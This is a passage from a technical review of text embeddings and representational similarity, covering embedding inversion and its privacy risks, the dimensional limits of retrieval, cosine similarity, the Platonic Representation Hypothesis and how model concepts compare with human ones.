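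Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes for this, the same kind of evidence that looked so good in the Manhattan case. Even the ellipse-fitting network scored 0.9 for force, perhaps because the force in these simulations depends only on the planet's position, which is part of the input. A score of 0.999 is harder to explain this way. A more convincing test would be to change the force represented in the network's activations and see whether the planet's predicted path changes.

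## How much of a text can one embedding hold?

Many programs use a model's vectors outside the model, most often for search. An embedding model turns each document into one vector in advance, and a database stores the vectors. When somebody asks a question, the model turns it into a vector too, and the program returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot product or cosine with it. A page of text becomes perhaps a thousand numbers, which can preserve a surprising amount of the wording and still work poorly for finding the right page.

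### Getting the text back

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct passages from their embeddings alone. Their method, Vec2Text, uses one network to guess a text from the vector. It then embeds the guess and compares the result with the target, and a second network uses the difference to correct the guess. The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept at each round, the method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word. It also recovered 89 per cent of patients' full names from hospital notes of the same length. These names were invented and had been inserted for research.

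Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the share of texts recovered exactly fell from 61 per cent at 32 tokens to 8 per cent at about 81, though most of the individual words were still right. The vector probably has enough room for the longer texts. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 15 bits to specify, so 81 tokens take about 1,200 bits, while the vector's 1,536 numbers, at 32 bits each, take up 49,152.

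Embeddings from newer models also leak text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used the same method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with only five rounds and one candidate at a time. They recovered 47 per cent of health-related instructions and 25 per cent of general ones, ignoring capitals, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The figures for Mistral's embedding model were 32 and 19 per cent.

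Morris and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors as a defence. At one noise level, search quality fell by only 2 per cent, but the reconstruction score fell to 13 per cent of its original value. Much of the information about a text's exact wording therefore lies in differences between vectors that are too small to have much effect on which document is nearest.

### Different prompts, different vectors

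*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers of the kind used in chatbots, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token.

The proof requires the vocabulary and the length of the text to be finite. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must take a finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The functions in the feed-forward layers must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. Someone could also break the result deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

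The argument starts from the squared distance between two prompts' vectors, as a function of the model's weights. A function this smooth is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights make an attention head copy the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights fall in the thin set with probability zero, and a training step can't collapse a whole region of possible weights into it.

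Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

They also recovered prompts exactly, but this required the activations at every position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so their program tries tokens until one reproduces it, then moves on to the second. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. The last vector alone would be enough in principle, but they left finding an efficient way to use it to later work.

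A vector need not stand for any text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only in the restricted sense that one can recover real text, not arbitrary inputs.

The theorem has consequences for privacy, since anyone who stores a model's activations is in effect storing what the user wrote. It is much less informative about what a model knows, because it already holds before training, and training changes only the form the information takes. Nikolaou and colleagues seem right to conclude that the information isn't missing when a probe fails, but this is equally true of an untrained model.

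### Four documents and six pairs

For search, the information has to be in a form that a dot product can use, and the number of dimensions matters for this. Suppose a database holds four documents and every question has two right answers, so there are six possible pairs of right answers.

If each of four documents is represented by a single number, the query is a single number too. A positive query ranks the two documents with the largest numbers highest, and a negative query ranks the two with the smallest numbers highest. No query can rank any of the other four pairs highest.

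In a plane, all six are possible if one document lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Put A at (0, 4), B at (−3, −2), C at (3, −2) and D at (0, 1):

| Query | A | B | C | D | Top pair | Top pair if the query is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | A and D | B and C |
| (−2, 1) | 4 | 4 | −8 | 1 | A and B | C and D |
| (2, 1) | 4 | −8 | 4 | 1 | A and C | B and D |

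Most embedding models, however, give every vector the same length. In two dimensions, this puts the documents on a circle, where none can lie inside the triangle formed by the other three. The two nearest to a query are then always neighbours on the circle, so only four of the six pairs are possible. A third dimension makes all six possible. The vectors for French, sport, question and code in the example of superposition have equal lengths, and the query (1, 0, 0) returns French and sport. The queries (−1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1) return the other five pairs.

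Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit of this kind. Let n be the number of documents, and suppose that for every set of k documents some query scores all of them at least 2γ above the rest. The number of dimensions d then has to satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 takes 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. Embeddings for web-scale search mostly have fewer than 1,000.

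This result depends on the gap. Without it, about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, as mathematicians showed in 1985. But Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the margin guaranteed by this construction is less than 10⁻²⁰ for pairs from 50,000 documents, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. They also proved that the best possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). This number grows very slowly with the size of the collection, which helps to explain why vectors with about 1,000 entries are enough to search billions of documents.

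Nobody will ever ask for most of the possible sets of 1,000 documents. Weller and colleagues reply that questions that join conditions with "or", such as a request for novels from 1849 or by George Sand, can connect documents that otherwise have nothing in common.

### The LIMIT test

To see how real models cope, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents that list what a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?". Each question has exactly two right documents, and the pairs come from a pool of 46 people, which gives nearly every possible pair. A smaller version contains only those 46. The scores are the percentage of right documents among the top 2 or the top 100:

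| Model | Small version, top 2 | Full version, top 2 | Full version, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25, keyword matching | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

Keyword matching, a method from the 1990s, beat all the neural models, but its score on the small version fell by nearly 90 per cent when the documents used synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 documents and 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly.

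These scores are very poor, but they don't show that the models have too few dimensions. When Weller and colleagues skipped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version. The number of dimensions needed also depends on the training method, since Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer with a different loss function.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, looked for the cause of retrieval failures in the query vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to search for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors found at least 95 per cent of the right documents, while query vectors from trained models rarely found more than half. The first result is a generous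 upper bound because the search used the right answers. For example, if a question has one right document and all vectors have the same length, that document's own vector is a perfect query.

The result on LIMIT is harder to explain away. After further training on some of the questions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered those perfectly but found only 6.8 per cent of the right documents for the rest, although it had seen every relevant document in training. The documents' positions allowed the right answers, but the model hadn't learned where to put new questions. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task in which a small network could place every query perfectly, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would take exponentially long to find that network. The task is contrived, and a method that uses individual examples solves it quickly.

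### One vector per token

GTE-ModernColBERT, the best neural model in the table, keeps a vector for every token instead of squeezing the whole document into one. It scores a document by matching each vector qᵢ of the question with the most similar vector dⱼ of the document:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The vector for "pizza" in the question only has to match the vector for "pizza" in the document, however many other things the person likes. After the same kind of further training, this model found 99.8 per cent of the right documents for LIMIT questions it hadn't seen. Newer multi-vector models also do better without this training. The model in *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) scores 91.4 on the small version of LIMIT.

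In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that the advantage of multiple vectors over one does not come only from training. Their queries combine m conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, as in "red or blue, and cotton or linen". For a certain family of such queries, the size of a single vector has to grow exponentially with m, while the total size of multiple vectors grows only as m⁶. The proof uses about 770 million vectors per document for just two conditions, so the practical evidence comes from their test with 50,000 shop products. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones in that test before further training, and about twice as high after it.

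Using multiple vectors per text takes more storage and computation. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) reports that a multi-vector index is tens of times larger than a single-vector one, so it recommends finding candidates with single vectors and reordering them with multiple vectors. *Hybrid-Vector Retrieval for Visually Rich Documents* (2025) supports this approach. On one collection of scanned pages, single vectors were 22.5 percentage points worse than multiple vectors at ranking the right page first, but only 0.63 points worse at getting it into the top 200.

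### When cosine doesn't track meaning

Cosine similarity can also mislead when the vectors are good. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied models that predict what a user will watch or buy from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. For a user at (3, 3) and two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the user's dot products with the films are 6 and 0, and the cosine between the films is 0.

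Multiplying the first entry of each film by 3 and dividing the user's first entry by 3 puts the films at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user at (1, 3). The dot products are still 6 and 0, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Doing the same to the second entry instead makes it −0.8. The model's predictions are identical in all three cases, so they don't determine whether the films are alike.

Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models with one common training objective. Another common objective fixes the scale, but nobody has shown that this scale is best for capturing meaning. Word2vec has a similar freedom, because its training objective uses only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, while people compare word vectors with one another. Training directly on cosine, as many search models do, removes this particular problem.

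The cosine similarity of two embeddings doesn't always match human judgement. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high cosine even though they contradict each other. Word frequency also distorts the measure. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT, cosine understates how similar people judge common words to be.

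Adding the word "not" to a text changes its embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed pictures and captions in the same space, and subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" for many different things. The difference was 31 per cent as long as the embedding and pointed in much the same direction for each thing, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. A probe could presumably detect such a consistent difference. But two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, so a search that ranks by cosine treats "a dog" and "not a dog" as nearly the same request.

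Further training can make the distance between two embeddings reflect more of the difference in meaning between their texts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* did this with sets of sentences that differ in negation or in how certain they sound. When it applied the method to larger language models, they handled negation better but scored somewhat lower on general benchmarks.

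## Do separately trained models arrive at the same structure?

Two embedding models can give the same sentence unrelated vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, compared the vectors that two models, GTR and Granite, gave the same texts and found an average cosine of −0.03. We can infer little about the models from this value, because each has its own arbitrary coordinates. But we can still compare how they arrange the texts by measuring representational similarity, the degree to which two systems place the same items near to and far from one another.

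*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that models arrange their representations more similarly as they become more capable, even if one model has seen only images and the other only text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and models converge on a shared statistical model of the world behind them.

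### One world behind images and captions

The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to learn one of these, and that training tends to favour simple solutions. All three pressures would push capable models towards the same representation.

To describe that place, they imagine a world made of separate events, each with exactly one image and one caption of its own. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random, much as word2vec does with neighbouring words. Its best possible vectors then satisfy

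f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

Suppose lightning occurs near dark clouds three times as often as chance would predict. Then pictures of lightning also occur near pictures of dark clouds three times as often as chance, and so do their captions, because each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption. The PMI is log 3 in both cases, so a model of the images and a model of the captions learn the same dot products, apart from the constant.

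Colours give some support to this. Huh and colleagues counted which colours occur within a few pixels of each other in photographs, and got roughly the same layout of colours as from language models' embeddings of colour words.

Real images and captions don't match one-to-one, though. An image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption contains everything in a picture of an eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases, and expect models to agree only as far as their inputs share information.

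### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, take the k items nearest to it in model A and the k nearest in model B, and count how many appear in both sets:

score(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score for the two models is the average over all items. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2, in which an image model and a language model each place the items along a line:

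| Item | Position by image | Position by caption | Two nearest by image | Two nearest by caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0 | 4 | husky, cat | husky, sledge | 0.5 |
| husky | 1 | 5 | wolf, cat | wolf, sledge | 0.5 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | husky, wolf | wolf, husky | 1 |
| sledge | 8 | 7 | car, cat | husky, wolf | 0 |
| car | 10 | 11 | sledge, cat | sledge, husky | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, which is what chance would produce. Two unrelated arrangements of n items score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 2/4 = 0.5. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance score is only about 0.01.

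Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They scored every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer by the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two layers shared, and kept the highest score for each pair of models. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The scores reached 0.16, which is about 16 times chance but fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or just weak agreement.

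### Fifteen million pictures

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. As the number of items rose from 1,024 to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself make the measure unusable.

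When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection, keeping it at 1 per cent, the image–text score stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent, so the original test had measured agreement about an item's broad surroundings. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains at least part of the fall mathematically. With k fixed, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, so the score compares the models at a finer scale. The models agree at the broader scale and mostly disagree at the finer one, so the lower score doesn't mean they have become less alike.

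Short captions might have limited the agreement between language and vision models, since a language model can't represent a pose that the caption doesn't mention. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and compared the rankings. Agreement rose with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement among vision models.

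One study concludes that images and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements of the details. Judging by its own figures, this may slightly overstate the difference. Among pictures within the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, so the two kinds of model evidently share some of the finer arrangement too.

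The score also has a weakness unrelated to the models. If each picture has several captions, the nearest neighbour of a caption may be another caption of the same picture. Koepke and colleagues found that the usual scores fell as they added captions or images to such collections, even when they counted any caption of the right picture as a match.

### The same neighbours at different distances

Other measures use all the distances or dot products at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes each model's table of dot products between items, adjusts it so that the average item vector is zero, and treats the table as one long vector. The score is the cosine between the two models' long vectors. Two models could share most of their neighbours and still have a low CKA, for example if the distances between unrelated items, such as dogs and tax forms, differ between the models.

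*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA tends to rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For unrelated vectors, it grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, and larger models usually have more dimensions. They also usually have more layers, which raises the highest score expected by chance across all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be greater than the highest of 100.

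To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recomputed the best score each time. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled versions exceed, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. Suppose a CKA of 0.30 has a τ of 0.25, while a neighbour score of 0.14 has a τ of 0.02. After calibration the CKA is only 0.07, but the neighbour score is still 0.12.

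Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Even between close neighbours, distances didn't match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how near they are.

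This finding seems to contradict Koepke and colleagues, who found agreement in broad structure but little in small neighbourhoods. Much of the contradiction comes from different uses of the word "local". Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, a neighbourhood size that Koepke and colleagues count as coarse. The two results could both hold if models agree on which items are in the nearest 1 per cent of a collection but disagree about the order of those items and about exact distances.

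Researchers disagree about whether the overall arrangement converges. Shi and colleagues point out that the layers with the highest chance scores can determine τ even if the best real score comes from other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the language model, the trend kept its direction. The correction itself may therefore have removed the trend, and the question remains open.

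*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared the overall arrangement of items in another way, using the shortest network of links that connects them all in each model. These networks generally became more alike as models grew, while exact distances did not. This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it looks, because about 88 per cent of the shared links in the pairs of models that Shi and colleagues examined joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score.

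Models can disagree about distances without having learned different things. Shi and colleagues proved this for two idealised learners trained on the same data with different objectives. If the squared distance between two items is D for the first learner, the second learner puts them at

2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting of the first learner's training objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Everything keeps the same neighbours in the same order, but the second squared distance is no longer twice the first, and CKA is below 1.

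### Newer models and better captions

Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would have representations more similar to those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including recent ones. As scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge rose, the newer models' similarity to the vision model DINOv2 levelled off instead of following the line fitted to the older models.

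Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected the captions. They measured the correlation between 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and their similarity to the vision model DINOv3:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 |
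| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Short, written by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |

Shortened captions preserve nearly all of the correlation, so it apparently depends on how well a caption describes the picture rather than on the caption's length. A Wikipedia caption may give the name and date of a battle but hardly mention what is in the picture, and a better language model can do little to make up for the missing description.

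The two studies are less opposed than they appear. Herbst and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation with the Wikipedia captions. They calculated it across old and new models combined, while Koepke and colleagues asked whether the new models continue the trend set by the old ones. A curve that rises and then flattens could produce both results. The correlation also depends on the ability tested. It was 0.73 for ARC, a science test, but not significant for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

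With good captions, image–text scores exceeded 0.3, higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match pictures with captions. Two models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. These tests again used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so they don't resolve the objection about finer structure.

To find the shared part of the vectors, Herbst and colleagues also reduced each model's vectors to the directions along which they vary most. About 100 directions were enough to preserve most of the similarity, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. When Koepke and colleagues did something similar with their rankings of distances, agreement was highest with three directions and fell as they added more. The difference probably comes from the measures, since three directions can separate animals from vehicles but more are needed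 to pick out an item's ten nearest neighbours.

### Translating vectors without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without being told which vectors correspond. Suppose one model places texts about sport, cooking and law so that sport and cooking are 3 apart, cooking and law 4, and sport and law 5. Another model has three unlabelled groups at the same distances. The two groups that are 5 apart must be sport and law, so the third is cooking. Sport is then the group 3 away from cooking, and law is the group 4 away. This method relies on the arrangement being irregular, because if all three distances were equal, they couldn't be used to tell the groups apart.

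Jha and colleagues built a system called vec2vec that does this for text embeddings. It takes a million vectors from each of two models, made from different texts, and learns to map both sets into a shared space and out again. Let F be the translation from model A to model B, and G the translation back. Part of the training is adversarial. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while F learns to produce vectors that the second network can't distinguish from real ones. Similar adversarial training takes place in the shared space.

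This alone would allow F to turn every recipe into a convincing vector for a tax form. Three further penalties restrict it. A vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own model should return unchanged, and so should one that goes to the other model and back:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖²

A translation that swapped recipes and tax forms would still pass the round-trip check if G swapped them back. The last penalty therefore applies when translation changes the dot products between the texts' vectors. Recipes and tax forms have different neighbours, so swapping them would change these dot products and incur the penalty. Removing either this penalty or the round-trip penalty cut accuracy from 91 per cent to zero for translation from the model GTE to GTR.

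The test was to translate a text's vector and see whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same text:

| Translation | Right text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Between text models built on different networks | 82–100% |
| The same pairs without translation | 0% |
| The same pairs on medical records | 1–60% |
| From text models to CLIP | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to text models | 0–72% |

All the test texts except the medical records came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers as the training texts. Three of the five text models were built on the same older network, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation, presumably because they had started from the same weights. The first row of the table leaves these pairs out. The result in that row is impressive, but the other rows seem to give little support for a universal language of meaning.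 Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best version.

A stolen database of vectors can therefore reveal information about the original text even if the thief doesn't know which model made the vectors. After translating the vectors, Jha and colleagues used existing methods to recover text from them. For some pairs of models, up to 80 per cent of the reconstructed emails revealed something about the originals, as judged by GPT-4o.

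*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) does as well as vec2vec or better with a much simpler method. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 groups, then matches groups across the models by comparing how similar each group is to the others in its own model, much like the triangles above. It repeats this 30 times with different groupings, finds the rotation that best fits all the matches, and then refines it. This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and needed 60,000 texts, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics chip and needed two million. The right text ranked first 96 to 100 per cent of the time.

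A linear map close to a rotation is enough to translate between the text models, which suggests that their arrangements are very similar. They aren't identical, because the average cosine between a translated vector and the real one was only 0.49 to 0.71, though Dar notes that subtracting the average vector beforehand lowers this figure. The right text was nearly always the nearest one, but it wasn't especially near, which fits the finding that models agree more on which items are neighbours than on the distances between them. Dar used the same collection of questions and answers, so these results don't overturn the weak ones on medical records.

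Rotations also seem to connect language models with vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) studied the vectors that most increase a model's tendency to produce a given word or to assign an image to a given class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned the vectors of the two kinds of model. The study then rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model then named a different object in that region, but not elsewhere in the image. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the rotated vector changed what the model did. However, the second model had also learned from text, so the experiment didn't test whether a vector from a text-only model would work in a vision-only one.

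### Shared world or shared data?

Language models learn from much of the same internet text, which could explain a lot of the similarity between them. Word counts alone can produce the circle of months, for example, so two models trained on similar text should both have one. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that overlapping internet data should produce agreement on broad categories.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) prefer to explain the similarity between models by the structure of the world. In their account, objects have attributes, and each model represents these attributes as directions, with some error of its own. They trained sparse autoencoders on several models and found that the resulting features often matched better across images and text than the original vectors did. Language models and text-embedding models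 also agreed more about common words than rare ones, roughly as if the error were inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the error.

The frequency result doesn't show whether two models share structure because they learned the same facts about the world or the same habits of writers. More examples would help them estimate both. A better test would vary the overlap between the two models' training data while keeping their capability the same.

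Models may also score as similar because their designs are similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 after training. Some of the similarity before training may be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues warned about, but the result shows that a high score between two language models need not come from anything they have learned.

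Comparing DINOv2 with a language model avoids some of these problems, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions. This makes the image–text scores more interesting than the higher scores between two language models. But people still chose what to photograph and what to write about. Dogs appear with leads in both photographs and stories partly because people keep dogs and partly because they like to photograph and write about them.

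Even perfect agreement would not show that the models are right. If most texts wrongly say that red enrages bulls, models trained on them may well all place "red" near "bull". Some philosophers also object to inferring a single underlying reality from any such agreement (*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026; *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026).

Poor agreement is just as hard to interpret. As the two-film example showed, the cosine between two items can change while every prediction stays the same. Two models could therefore learn the same thing about their data and still get a low similarity score.

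## How closely does the structure match human concepts?

Two models can agree about which things are alike and still disagree with people. Checking whether a model agrees with people requires a measure of human concepts to compare with the model's vectors, and psychologists have collected several kinds since the 1970s.

### Measuring concepts in people

The simplest measure is category membership, which is whether people count something as a bird, a fruit or a piece of furniture. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people see some members of a category as more typical than others. They rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash.

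Feature norms are collections of people's answers about the properties of things. Some studies ask people to list properties, while others ask for ratings. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The norms give "table" a single set of ratings, although a wooden table and a data table are very different to touch. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) found that ratings of a word on its own probably reflect its most common meaning.

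In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (*VICE*, 2022), and pick the one that fits least. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as foods when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

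The standard set of 1,854 objects allows about 1.06 billion such triplets. Researchers have collected 4.7 million judgements, less than half a per cent of that number, so a program has to generalise from them. It gives each object a vector and adjusts the vectors until they predict the choices:

p(suit and car go together) = e^(suit · car) / (e^(suit · car) + e^(suit · flamingo) + e^(flamingo · car))

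If the three dot products are 2, 1 and 0, people should pick the flamingo as the odd one out 67 per cent of the time, the car 24 per cent and the suit 9 per cent.

To compare a model's concepts with people's, researchers can either read vectors from the model's activations or ask it the same questions they ask people. Reading activations requires choosing a layer, a token position and a measure of distance, and outsiders cannot do this when a company keeps its model's weights private. Prompting works with any chatbot, but the answers also depend on how well the model follows instructions. The two methods can give quite different results for the same model.

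### Categories and typicality in the vectors

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the classic ratings by Rosch and others, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with vectors from more than 40 models of 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They divided each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points so that each is close to the centre of its cluster.

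Adjusted mutual information measures how well the clusters match the categories, and is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Vectors from the embedding matrix scored about 0.45 on average, and those from each model's best layer about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Even word2vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern models, so statistics about neighbouring words are apparently almost enough to separate categories such as fruit and furniture.

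Typicality was much harder to find. Shani and colleagues took the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, and word2vec and GloVe were also among the better models.

These correlations come from the embedding matrix. A modern model can compute what a robin is like in later layers, so the matrix doesn't need to store much of this information. But the layers that best separated categories did even worse on typicality, so the choice of layer isn't the whole explanation. Cosine is also a narrow measure. It depends partly on how common a word is, and a model could represent typicality along a direction that has little effect on the cosine between "robin" and "bird".

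### Does better compression mean less meaning?

Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose meaning as a result. They base it on a score for any way of sorting items into groups, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals

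I(X; C) = log₂ n − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …) / n

For eight items in two groups of four, log₂ 8 is 3 and each group contributes 4 × log₂ 4 = 8, so the complexity is 3 − 16/8 = 1 bit. The complexity is 0 bits for a single group of eight and 3 bits for eight groups of one. The second term, distortion, usually falls as complexity rises, because items in smaller groups tend to be closer together.

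With β set to 1, the k-means clusters scored better than the human categories for every model and every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues interpret this to mean that models favor statistical efficiency, while people accept less compact categories that preserve more nuance.

The trouble is that the distances are distances in the model's own space, and k-means chooses its clusters to make exactly those distances small. Suppose a model places a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6 along a line:

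| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means: robin, sparrow / penguin, seal | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| People: robin, sparrow, penguin / seal | 0.81 bits | 3.5 | 4.31 |

The human grouping scores much worse than the k-means grouping, even though it is simpler and puts the penguin with the other birds. This result does not show how much the model's vectors preserve about penguins. Running k-means on distances taken from people's similarity judgements would be a useful control. K-means would probably beat the human categories there too, since many people would put a penguin near a seal.

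Two other results from the study also count against the idea that compression loses meaning. BERT and the old word vectors had the best trade-off between complexity and distortion, and they also matched human judgments of typicality most closely. A model's L did not correlate significantly with its score on the general knowledge test MMLU.

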